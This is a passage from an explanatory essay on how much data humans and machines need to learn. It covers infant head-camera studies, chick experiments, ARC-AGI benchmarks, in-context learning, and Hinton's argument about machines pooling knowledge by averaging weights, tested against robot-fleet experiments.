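Orhan and Lake trained networks on up to 200 hours of head-camera footage without labels, and the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. In a separate study, Orhan used up to 5,000 hours of similar video and larger networks. From the trend, he estimated that 20,000 hours, about what a five-year-old has seen, could bring a network of 2.5 billion parameters to human level on ImageNet. The forecast is encouraging for scaling, but it extrapolates to four times as much video and a network four times as large as any he tested.

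BabyView, a newer collection of sharper head-camera video, had grown to about 1,500 hours by 2025. Its creators found that networks improved with more of this footage but did worse than networks trained on carefully selected pictures, especially at vision. In *Baby Scale*, language models trained on all the transcripts chose the grammatical sentence about two-thirds of the time but did barely better than chance on tests of world knowledge.

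### Chicks and vision transformers

Newly hatched chicks allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can control everything they see. Justin Wood's laboratory raised chicks in chambers that contained a single virtual object, shown from a narrow range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first such object they see and walk towards it. When the researchers later showed them that object and a different one, the chicks recognised the original even from new angles.

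In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around it and recorded 80,000 images of what it would have seen. They trained vision transformers on these images without labels, teaching them to treat views close together in time as similar. The transformers then solved the same recognition task as the chicks. This type of network is known for needing hundreds of millions of photographs, but on this task it needed no more data than a newborn chick.

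The type of data probably helps explain this. Web photographs show unrelated scenes, while an animal's successive views nearly always show the same things from slightly different positions. In other work from the laboratory, chicks raised with objects that changed abruptly had trouble recognising them from new angles, which suggests that chicks use this continuity too.

The comparison was not entirely equal. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read out the transformers' answers, using labelled views of the objects, which the chicks never received. Linking views that are close in time is also a form of built-in structure, though a very general one. And telling two objects apart is much easier than what a child learns in her first years.

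### Innate structure, richer input or active learning

The chick experiments weaken the case for innate knowledge of what objects look like, at least for recognising them from new angles. The grammar results are more compatible with innate structure, because general learners did not master the rule for forming questions when trained on about as much language as a child receives. But if those learners lack a bias that children have, it could as easily be a general one, like the chicks' reliance on continuity in time, as a rule of grammar.

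Blind children learn to talk, so sight can't be essential to learning language, which weakens the case that richer input explains children's efficiency. Adding pictures has also not helped BabyLM models much so far. In 2024, no entry that combined pictures and text beat the organisers' own models, though this may reflect the methods more than the value of seeing.

Active learning, in which the learner chooses its own tests, can in principle save a lot of data. Suppose a boundary lies somewhere along a thousand positions, and each test shows which side of it a position is on. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about 10 tests to find the exact boundary. One that is given positions at random needs about 1,500 on average. A baby who drops a spoon again to see what happens is choosing her own test, but a language model doesn't choose the text it is pretrained on.

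Experiments with animals and infants suggest that activity matters even when the input is the same. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The kittens that rode failed to use sight properly to guide their paws until they had been free to walk for a day or two. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they played with a live speaker, but not from video or audio recordings of the same material.

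Language models have not yet gained as much from interaction as children do. In the 2025 BabyLM contest, a new track let a larger model correct or score a small model's writing, but Charpentier and colleagues report that this was less effective than ordinary pretraining. Feedback on finished text offers a learner much less than a parent does by noticing what a child is looking at and naming it.

If children's word learning does accelerate, a fixed innate bias can't fully explain it, because the bias would help from the first month and children start slowly. Something must improve with age, whether through an inherited schedule of brain growth or through what the child has already learned. To help separate these explanations, in 2007 Jesse Snedeker and colleagues studied preschoolers adopted from China into American families, whose brains were much more mature than infants' when they began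 learning English. They learned words faster than infants but went through the same early stages, first learning mostly names for things, then more verbs and grammatical words. Their speed could come from maturity or from having already learned one language, but the order of the stages seems to depend on how much English a child knows, not on the child's age.

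## How many examples a trained learner needs for a new task

The adopted preschoolers were several years old and already had another language when they began learning English. Counting only the English they heard measures their new-task efficiency, or how little data they needed for one more task. Measuring their efficiency over a lifetime requires counting everything they had heard since birth.

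A learner can need a lot of data over its lifetime and still learn each new task from very little. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, could learn any new task from 3,300 tokens of instructions. It would learn new tasks quickly, but it would still be a very inefficient learner over its lifetime, because it would have to learn ten billion tasks before the instructions added up to as much text as its pretraining.

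### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet made this kind of efficiency the definition of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill alone proves little, because developers can buy it with unlimited practice data or write it into a program by hand. Without its weighting factors, his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

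Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty against the shortest program that would do the task well. Priors are the share of that program that the learner has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives while practising, so noise and things it already knows don't count. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that is missing from the simplest rule that fits the practice cases. If a test only repeats the practice cases, its generalisation difficulty is zero and passing it earns no credit.

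Suppose one learner starts with 10% of the solution and needs experience worth 140% of it, because it doesn't learn everything the first time. Another starts with 90% and needs experience worth only 60%. They get the same score on the same task, although the second needed less than half as much experience.

Pretraining counts against a language model whether we treat the blank network or the finished model as the learner. The relevant text is experience for the blank network, while what the finished model learned from that text is a prior. A person's childhood and inheritance count in the same way. But very little of 33 trillion tokens bears on any one puzzle, so token counts greatly overstate experience in Chollet's sense. Nobody can calculate exact values for priors and experience, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. In practice, Chollet looks for tasks on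 which people and machines need the same few priors.

### Twenty hours at the wheel

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for 400,000 times as long as the teenager practiced, but only 86 times as long as the teenager has been awake since birth.

Neither ratio compares how efficiently trained learners pick up a new task. The teenager is already a trained learner when he or she starts to drive, while a driving network that starts from random parameters has to learn what a moving object is from the same footage it uses to learn to change lanes. A fair test would first train a machine on a broad range of experience, then count only its hours of driving practice.

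Byrnes accepts this but thinks machines would fail the fair test too, because self-driving car companies would already be using any general algorithm that could pass it.

What companies do is only indirect evidence of what algorithms can do, because much of a fleet's mileage serves to prove that the cars are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than American drivers. The drivers' rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

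(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = 275 million miles

A network that had learned to drive in 20 hours would still need those miles. Teenagers don't have to meet this requirement, even though American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. An established company therefore gains less from quick learning than Byrnes's argument assumes. But a newcomer without a fleet would gain a great deal, so the absence from the market of an algorithm that learns this quickly is some evidence that he is right.

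### A game without its familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a new game. They made versions of a simple platform game that withheld the cues people rely on. One version showed meaningful objects, such as monsters, as plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, hid ladders and platforms in a textured background, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side.

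Several of these changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. The researchers also ran a curiosity-driven reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game. Removing the meanings of objects barely affected the agent, since it had never used them. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

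Familiar cues therefore made people more than ten times faster. Some of that advantage must be learned, because nobody inherits the idea that a key opens a door. Expectations about gravity and solid objects could come from evolution or from childhood, and an experiment on adults can't separate the two. The tenfold figure may overstate how much the cues help, since players facing a misleading background have to unlearn false expectations as well as manage without the familiar cues.

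Even in the hardest version, players kept their sense that objects persist and that actions have causes. In the games that Tsividis and colleagues used, people also saw only coloured blocks and still learned quickly, but most of their other expectations still held.

### Learning from the input

Pretraining may give a language model a similar head start for in-context learning, in which the model learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each transformer layer can add information from earlier tokens to the representation of a later one, so the examples change what the network computes and therefore what it predicts.

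In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one component that does this, the induction head. If the current token appeared earlier in the input, the head finds that place and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "zib 4, kal 7, zib", it makes 4 more likely, even if "zib" never occurred in training.

The same year, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on series of number problems, each series generated by a new random linear function with 20 unknown coefficients. Twenty equations are normally enough to find 20 unknowns, and the network's error was close to zero after about 20 examples of a function it had never been trained on. A network with fixed weights can thus learn a new function from about the theoretical minimum number of examples, though this one had first been trained on millions of other functions.

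When a task uses a common language, the examples in a prompt may only cue a skill the model learned in training. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with random labels, such as film reviews marked good or bad by chance, and accuracy barely fell. Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a better test of learning a new task because almost none of it is online. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences as input, and the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations.

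### Puzzles with a few examples each

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects and basic geometry.

People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, compared with 30 seconds on the original, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and reports a human score of 100%, which means that people collectively solved every puzzle, not that any one person solved them all.

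Machines have improved quickly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

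The competition also limits computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips. The contest has 240 puzzles, so the entry averaged three minutes per puzzle, less than a person takes. Pretraining its language model took far more computation.

### Games with no instructions

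ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions or stated goal. Scoring depends on how many actions the player uses:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. A model that needs ten times as many actions scores 1%. The formula caps the credit for using fewer actions than people, gives later levels more weight, and gives no credit for unfinished levels. Reasoning and running code outside the game don't count as actions, so the score measures how little experience a model needs, regardless of how much compute it uses.

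Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve every game is therefore about the better players. The baseline also leaves out anyone who gave up on a level.

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's report give the later scores in the table. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

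| Model | Date | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7%, for $26,000 | 99.9%, for $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If the $19,000 covered all 55 games in the test set, each game cost about $340, while the foundation's human testers earned at most about $21 a game.

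Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same change had tripled the scores of its earlier GPT-5.6. The low scores were partly due to forgetting. People in the tests could remember their own reasoning, so the right-hand column compares how quickly people and models learn more fairly.

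A stronger objection is that models may have practised on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of such tasks for training, and suggests that this happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's number codes for colours in its reasoning without having been given them. In Chollet's formula, such practice enlarges the denominator, so the same score receives less credit. The foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones to make practice less useful. Many of the human players had presumably practised too, on ordinary video games.

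### Whether the tests reward visual habits

People see an ARC grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as rows of numbers. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to build in assumptions suited to pictures, such as that position has two dimensions and that a shape stays the same shape when it moves or grows. They trained a small, 18-million-parameter vision transformer on ARC data alone, using 400 puzzles with about a thousand extra generated examples each, and then added these assumptions.

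For each new puzzle, the network trained for about 70 seconds on the two to four examples provided, along with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies. The visual assumptions raised its score on the original ARC puzzles by 27.7 points, to 54.5%. A group of such networks reached 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. Tiny networks with no language can therefore match the average person on these puzzles if they have the right visual assumptions. But the group scored only 11.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so those assumptions are not nearly enough for them.

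*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games to perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it used software from Duke University, even though the format of the frames stayed the same. But the software let the model run code on past frames, which could have improved its perception as well as its planning, so the result doesn't rule out perception as the obstacle.

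If visual habits do matter, they give people an advantage over the machines. The machines' early failures are then weaker evidence of how fast they learn, and their later successes are more impressive.

DiG-bench, a set of games from August 2026, mostly avoids the problem by showing only short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one game, the player asks whether chosen strings obey a hidden rule and then must classify new ones, losing a life for each mistake. At least one human player solved each game at the first attempt, though not the same player every time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schema* that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with basic software and all 21 with their own software.

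Their software has the model write its theory of the game as a program and check it against everything that has happened so far. It also stops the model's plan at the first wrong prediction. Without this stop, Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest public ARC-AGI-3 games fell from 72.9% to 52.4%. In one level, the model assumed it could reuse refuelling stations and made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction. Much of the efficiency evidently comes from catching wrong predictions quickly.

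Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on MazeBench, which takes tens of thousands of moves. With their software, the model matched the median of the 50 best human players. So current models can learn several kinds of unfamiliar game from about as much experience as people need, provided they can keep track of what they have found.

### Practice for professional skills

Patel argues from professional work that trained models still learn slowly. Most professions have many unwritten rules to learn, far more than a game does. He cites job listings from Mercor and Surge, which supply training data to AI companies. The listings are for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to write sample market research. He says teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

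Reinforcement learning needs these examples because it can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 attempts, that chance is 63% when p is one in a thousand and 0.1% when p is one in a million.

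Expert examples raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, enough for practice to begin. Even then, a pass-or-fail mark gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt. A student whose teacher explains what went wrong learns much more from each attempt, which is partly why she needs only one or two attempts where the model needs hundreds or thousands.

Defenders of current models reply that a model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface once and then use it correctly, with no experts involved. Both observations can be true of the same model. The documentation states what each command does, and pretraining included thousands of similar interfaces, whereas much of what makes a merger review good isn't written down anywhere.

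The number of experts that companies hire also doesn't show how many examples a model needs. A company will keep buying examples as long as they improve the product enough to pay for themselves. To find the minimum, researchers have to reduce the data until the model gets worse at the task.

Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning on a great many attempts at a single problem. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 36% to 73.6%, as much as when they trained it on 1,200 problems. Some of the gain came from presenting answers properly, and the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so the reinforcement learning probably drew out an existing ability more than it taught a new one.

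Patel also argues that data must be driving progress because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, he reasons, but they can't copy its hidden training methods. However, a model trained on those answers can also pick up any skill the original gained from better methods, so quick copying doesn't show whether data or methods produced the skill.

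### Skills in the input and skills in the weights

A model loses what it learns from its input when the session ends, unless software saves it. Frieder's game-playing agents test guesses about a game with short runs of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The model's weights are never trained on the test games. Hu and colleagues' networks instead change their weights for every puzzle.

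A skill stored in a model's weights is available in every session, to every copy of the model, without taking up room in the input. But training a skill into the weights usually takes more examples than showing it in the input, and may damage older skills. It can also leave the knowledge less flexible. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as "this person composed this piece of music". If the training text always put the person's name first, the models could not answer when asked who had composed the piece. When the same sentence was in the input, they could identify the composer from the piece or the piece from the composer.

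Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models often generalise better from material in their input than from training on the same material. They partly remedied this by having the model work out what follows from a text in its input and adding those conclusions to the training data. This uses more compute to learn more from the same text.

People seem to carry skills over from one day to the next without any such procedure. Someone who learns a game on Monday usually plays it better on Tuesday without consulting notes. A model can use files to carry over a skill that consists of rules that fit on a page. Files are less useful for steering a car, or for a lawyer's sense of which clause will cause trouble, because even people who have those skills struggle to write them down.

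## Whether many connected machines learn from data better than one

A developer can copy a model's weights to another computer in minutes, along with every skill stored in them. People can't copy their skills to one another this way. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this difference makes digital systems far better than people at acquiring knowledge. A group of machines can take in much more than a person can, but that doesn't show that the group needs less data than a single machine would.

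### Hinton's argument

Hinton gives the argument in the abstract of a talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and has repeated it in later lectures and interviews. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Identical copies of a digital model can run on many computers, and each connection does the same job in every copy.
2. Each copy can study different data and work out how its weights should change to fit them.
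3. The copies can average these changes and all adopt the result, so each benefits from what the others saw.
4. If the model has a trillion connections, each exchange moves about a trillion bits. A person's sentence carries perhaps a few hundred.
5. People can't exchange connection strengths. A student has to imitate what a teacher says and does, which is slow.
6. Connected digital systems can therefore acquire much more knowledge than any one person.

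The figure of a trillion bits comes from a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence of a hundred characters contains about 100 bits of information, though it takes 800 bits to store. At 100 bits each, one exchange moves as many bits as ten billion such sentences. A person listening at 13 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister give, would need about 2,400 years to hear that much. Hinton's own comparison is more cautious, with the copies being "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", according to the abstract of his 2025 lecture in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

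The copies have to be identical for this to work. Two networks that start from different random weights may both learn to detect ears, but usually with different units. Averaging their weights could mix one network's ear detector with the other's wheel detector and ruin both. Brains have the same problem, since no two are wired the same way. Hinton adds that a digital model's knowledge, unlike a brain's, lasts as long as someone keeps its weights.

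He concludes that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. His conclusion combines three quantities that can change independently: how fast a group gathers and processes data, how much data a skill needs, and how much each finished learner costs.

### What averaging does

A batch is the set of examples a network studies before each adjustment of its weights. Suppose n copies start with the same weights and each studies its own batch of b examples. Each copy works out the adjustment that every one of its examples calls for and takes the average. Call the result g₁ for the first copy, g₂ for the second, and so on. The copies then average their averages:

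(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n = (sum of the adjustments for all n × b examples) / (n × b)

The right-hand side is what a single network would calculate from all n × b examples in one large batch. So n copies that average after every step end up with the same weights as one learner that sees the same data in batches n times larger.

Developers already train large models this way. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a robot-control model on 256 chips with batches of 8,192 examples, or 32 per chip. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip with enough memory would need about 800 years, while 10,000 chips working perfectly together would need about a month. Either way, the model would have to read the same 33 trillion tokens.

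Averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. Suppose a thousand copies are reading different texts, and only one reads a sentence about a newly discovered beetle. Learning from that sentence alone would raise a certain weight by 0.4, and nothing the other copies read affects that weight. After averaging, every copy raises it by 0.0004. Developers can partly compensate by making larger adjustments, since an average over more examples is more reliable. But a single exchange doesn't teach every copy a fact that only one of them has read.

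To reduce communication, developers can let each copy take many steps before averaging, though the equation above is then no longer exact. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model this way, using eight groups of chips that exchanged changes only once every 500 steps. The model was about as good as one trained with an exchange at every step, so the method greatly reduced communication but did not help the copies learn more from the text.

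Copies of a chatbot normally don't pool data while serving customers. Their weights stay fixed, so they learn nothing from a million conversations unless the company uses those conversations in later training.

### When extra copies stop helping

A batch of examples gives an estimate of which way the weights should move. A larger batch improves the estimate, but by less and less, just as polling a thousand voters is much better than polling ten, but polling ten million is hardly better than polling one million. Once the estimate is good, extra examples mostly confirm it. They don't make it possible to take one huge step either, because the best direction changes as the weights move.

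The usual formula for this trade-off is

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Reaching a given level of performance takes S training steps and E processed examples. S_min is the fewest steps that could be enough with very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that could be enough with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

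Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, so the critical batch size is 1,000. If each copy handles 100 examples at a time, the formula gives these results.

| Copies | Total batch | Steps needed | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

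The first tenfold increase in copies makes training 5.5 times faster, the next makes it 1.8 times faster, and the last saves only 8% of the steps. Across all three increases, the number of examples processed rises almost a hundredfold. Some of those examples may be repeats, so the need for fresh data could grow less than this, but averaging does not reduce it.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) reports critical batch sizes ranging from 20, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million. The researchers could predict the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten by measuring how much the adjustments for individual examples differ. The more they differ, the more examples it is worth averaging. These differences can change a lot during training, so the useful number of copies can change too. The high critical batch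 sizes support Hinton's case, because thousands of copies could all speed up learning on a task where the critical batch size is in the millions.

### Whether a trillion bits is a trillion bits of knowledge

Hinton compares weight changes with sentences by the size of the message, but most of the bits in a weight change carry no new information about the world. The copies calculate the change from their current weights and a batch of data, so it can't contain more new information than the batch does. A batch of 4 million tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains about 16 million bits. Even if the network extracted all of them, they would be only 1/62,500 of a trillion-bit message.

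The limited capacity of a model also suggests that each exchange adds far less than a trillion bits of knowledge. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 2 trillion bits. At a trillion bits per exchange, it would be full after two exchanges, yet training a large model usually takes hundreds of thousands. Engineers can also leave out most of each message. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that copies of a model could hold back 99.9% of the changes at each step, accumulating small changes until they were large enough to send, without making the model less accurate.

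Counting bits also understates how useful a sentence can be. "The bridge is closed" takes about 20 bits, but a driver who hears it can change her route because she already knows what bridges are and where the other one is. The sentence only has to pick out one of the possibilities she can already imagine.

A fairer comparison would measure how much better each learner performs after an hour of sharing. Machines would still do very well on skills that people can't put into words. A surgeon can't explain her finger movements in enough detail to replace a student's years of practice, but an exact copy of a robot's weights contains everything the robot has learned about moving its fingers. That advantage comes from copying, so it would exist even if a single robot had done all the learning.

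### Ninety-six robots packing phones

Robots are a good test of pooling data because a single robot can't speed up its own experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model. In the hardest of its five tasks, which took two to three minutes, a robot had to pack a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and close the lid.

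The robots sent recordings to a central system instead of averaging weights among themselves. The system trained one shared policy, the network that chooses the robots' movements, and sent updated versions back. People had already trained the starting policy by demonstrating the task and correcting the robots' mistakes. After that, they only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

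Successful recordings went into a common pool. When a robot failed, the system took about three seconds of recording from before the failure and searched the pool for the ten most similar moments. It then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments, so a robot that kept toppling the lid could learn from others that had placed it properly.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each fleet size and tested each one 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The robot-hours below are estimates based on the 96-robot run, in which each robot ran for about 6.9 hours.

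| Robots | Robot-hours | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 79.2% | 25 |
| 4 | 28 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 55 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 110 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 220 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 440 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 660 | 98.3% | 2 |

Six people controlling the same robots remotely succeeded in 75% of trials overall, with individual rates ranging from 25% to 95%. The policy from the largest fleet was more reliable than any of them. The difference between 64 and 96 robots could be luck, since it rests on four trials.

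With fleets of four and eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started. The researchers suggest that small fleets did not record enough kinds of success to cover the ways the policy could fail. The pooled data also left out the original demonstrations, so training on a narrow set of new recordings may have damaged older skills.

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data. Their data was also more varied, because even robots of the same model differ slightly in their joints and cameras. The table therefore can't show whether quantity or variety caused the improvement. The researchers could have tested this by comparing 16 robots working for six days with 96 robots working for one. Both fleets would have collected 660 robot-hours of data, so quantity would explain the improvement if they did equally well, while a better result from the larger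 fleet would mean that the variety among its robots made each hour of data more useful.

Another part of the experiment suggests that variety matters. When people corrected only one robot's mistakes, the resulting policy often failed on other robots. In stool assembly, the success rate fell from 63% before the corrections to 2% after them. The policy may have adapted to one robot's peculiarities and one operator's habits. But a single robot also supplied the least data, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of data quantity either.

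The choice of recordings clearly affected how much the robots learned from their data. Without the search for moments similar to each failure, policies trained with 16 robots failed 43 times, compared with 16 times when the search was on. The fleet size and working time were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the learning method.

It also mattered that the robots collected data independently. Some finished attempts much faster than others, and the fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average. The researchers calculated that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every update had waited for one finished attempt from each robot. Hinton's copies, which all exchange changes at the same moment, would lose time in the same way if they had to act in the physical world.

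### Pooling experience from different bodies

Identical robots can share experience more easily than robots with different bodies. A movement that closes one robot's gripper might do nothing on a robot with five fingers, so experience from one may be useless or misleading to the other.

Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration led by Google DeepMind, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot to test whether robots learn better from shared data. In laboratories with little data of their own, a network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratories' own methods. In laboratories with plenty of data, the same network did no better than one trained on the laboratory's data alone, and only a much larger network benefited from the pool.

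The researchers also tested one of Google's robots on skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own. Adding the pooled data raised its success rate from 27% to 76%. When they left out the collection containing those skills, the rate reached only 43%, so the robot evidently benefited from the variety in the pooled data.

Zheng and colleagues went further and pooled 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore on their heads, about as many hours as a five-year-old has been awake. The video showed more than 6,000 tasks in nearly 10,000 places. Software estimated how each person's wrists and fingers moved, then translated the finger movements into those of a robot hand with 22 joints. The network learned to predict these movements.

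They repeated the training with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. Each doubling reduced the prediction error by about the same amount, and robots controlled by the resulting networks got further through their tasks. This is good evidence that pooled human experience helps a machine with a different body, but the returns diminish. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduced the error about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with ten times as much added video.

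To help the network handle the differences between human and robot bodies, Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. The robot could then learn a version of shirt folding from one new demonstration and succeed up to 88% of the time, though it had seen other kinds of folding before. Pretraining on human video also raised success by more than 30 percentage points on a robot with three-fingered hands. Pooling therefore reduced the robot data needed for a new task, but it required a large amount of human data beforehand.

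### How much of the shared experience is new

A thousand cars on the same motorway record nearly the same thing a thousand times. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much an average gains from observations that resemble one another. If any two of n observations have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 96 robots would be worth about nine independent robots, and even a million would be worth only ten. Real experience is more complicated than this, since the millionth car might be the only one to meet an escaped horse. But the formula shows why a count of machines or hours can greatly overstate how much they learn.

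Identical copies are especially prone to this problem because, in the same situation, they tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving copies different tasks or making them act partly at random.

Networks that stay different from one another can save data in a way that identical copies can't. Kim and colleagues trained ensembles, which combine the networks' predictions instead of their weights, and these needed up to 3.75 times less text than a single ordinary network. Many connected machines can therefore learn more from the same data than one machine, though the measured savings are modest. The savings come from differences between the machines' predictions, which averaging weights at every step would prevent.

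Human work can also limit how much a fleet learns. In the 96-robot run, people had to judge 9,834 attempts and reset the scene after each one. The run didn't need new expert demonstrations, but ten times as many robots would still need about ten times as many people to do this work. AI systems that write software or prove theorems are easier to scale because a program can check their work and start the next attempt.

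### People pool experience too

Hinton compares a group of connected machines with one person, but people also share what they learn. Because mathematicians wrote down their work, a student who takes calculus learns in a year what took them centuries to work out.

Language models depend on the same process. Hinton himself explains in an interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Jany Hejuan Zhao, 2025), that people have spent a long time abstracting interesting concepts, which then show up in language. A model trained on text starts with the results of that work. Its training corpus is large partly because billions of people have recorded what they know, and averaging weights only lets many chips process it at once.

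In a talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compared the computation used to train a model with the computation a brain does in a lifetime. Someone in the audience suggested multiplying the human figure by eight billion people. He replied that a person may not benefit from the other eight billion any more than a machine does. That seems right for text, which both can read. A person gets more than a model does from a teacher who watches her work and corrects her, but a model can read far more of what other people have written.

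Teaching, unlike averaging, can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In the earlier example of a boundary along a thousand positions, even a learner who chose her own tests needed about 10. A teacher who knows where the boundary is can show her just the two positions on either side of it, which is enough if she knows there is only one boundary.

Some human efficiency must come from this kind of help. A student doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that led to a scientific theory, because her textbook presents the theory with a few cases chosen to make it clear. Culture explains less about how a toddler learns to talk. Other people supply the language, but the toddler still has to work out its grammar from a few million sentences, mostly without lessons.

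Machines can also teach each other by writing explanations and exercises, but a full count of the data should include what the teacher used.

### When inefficient training pays

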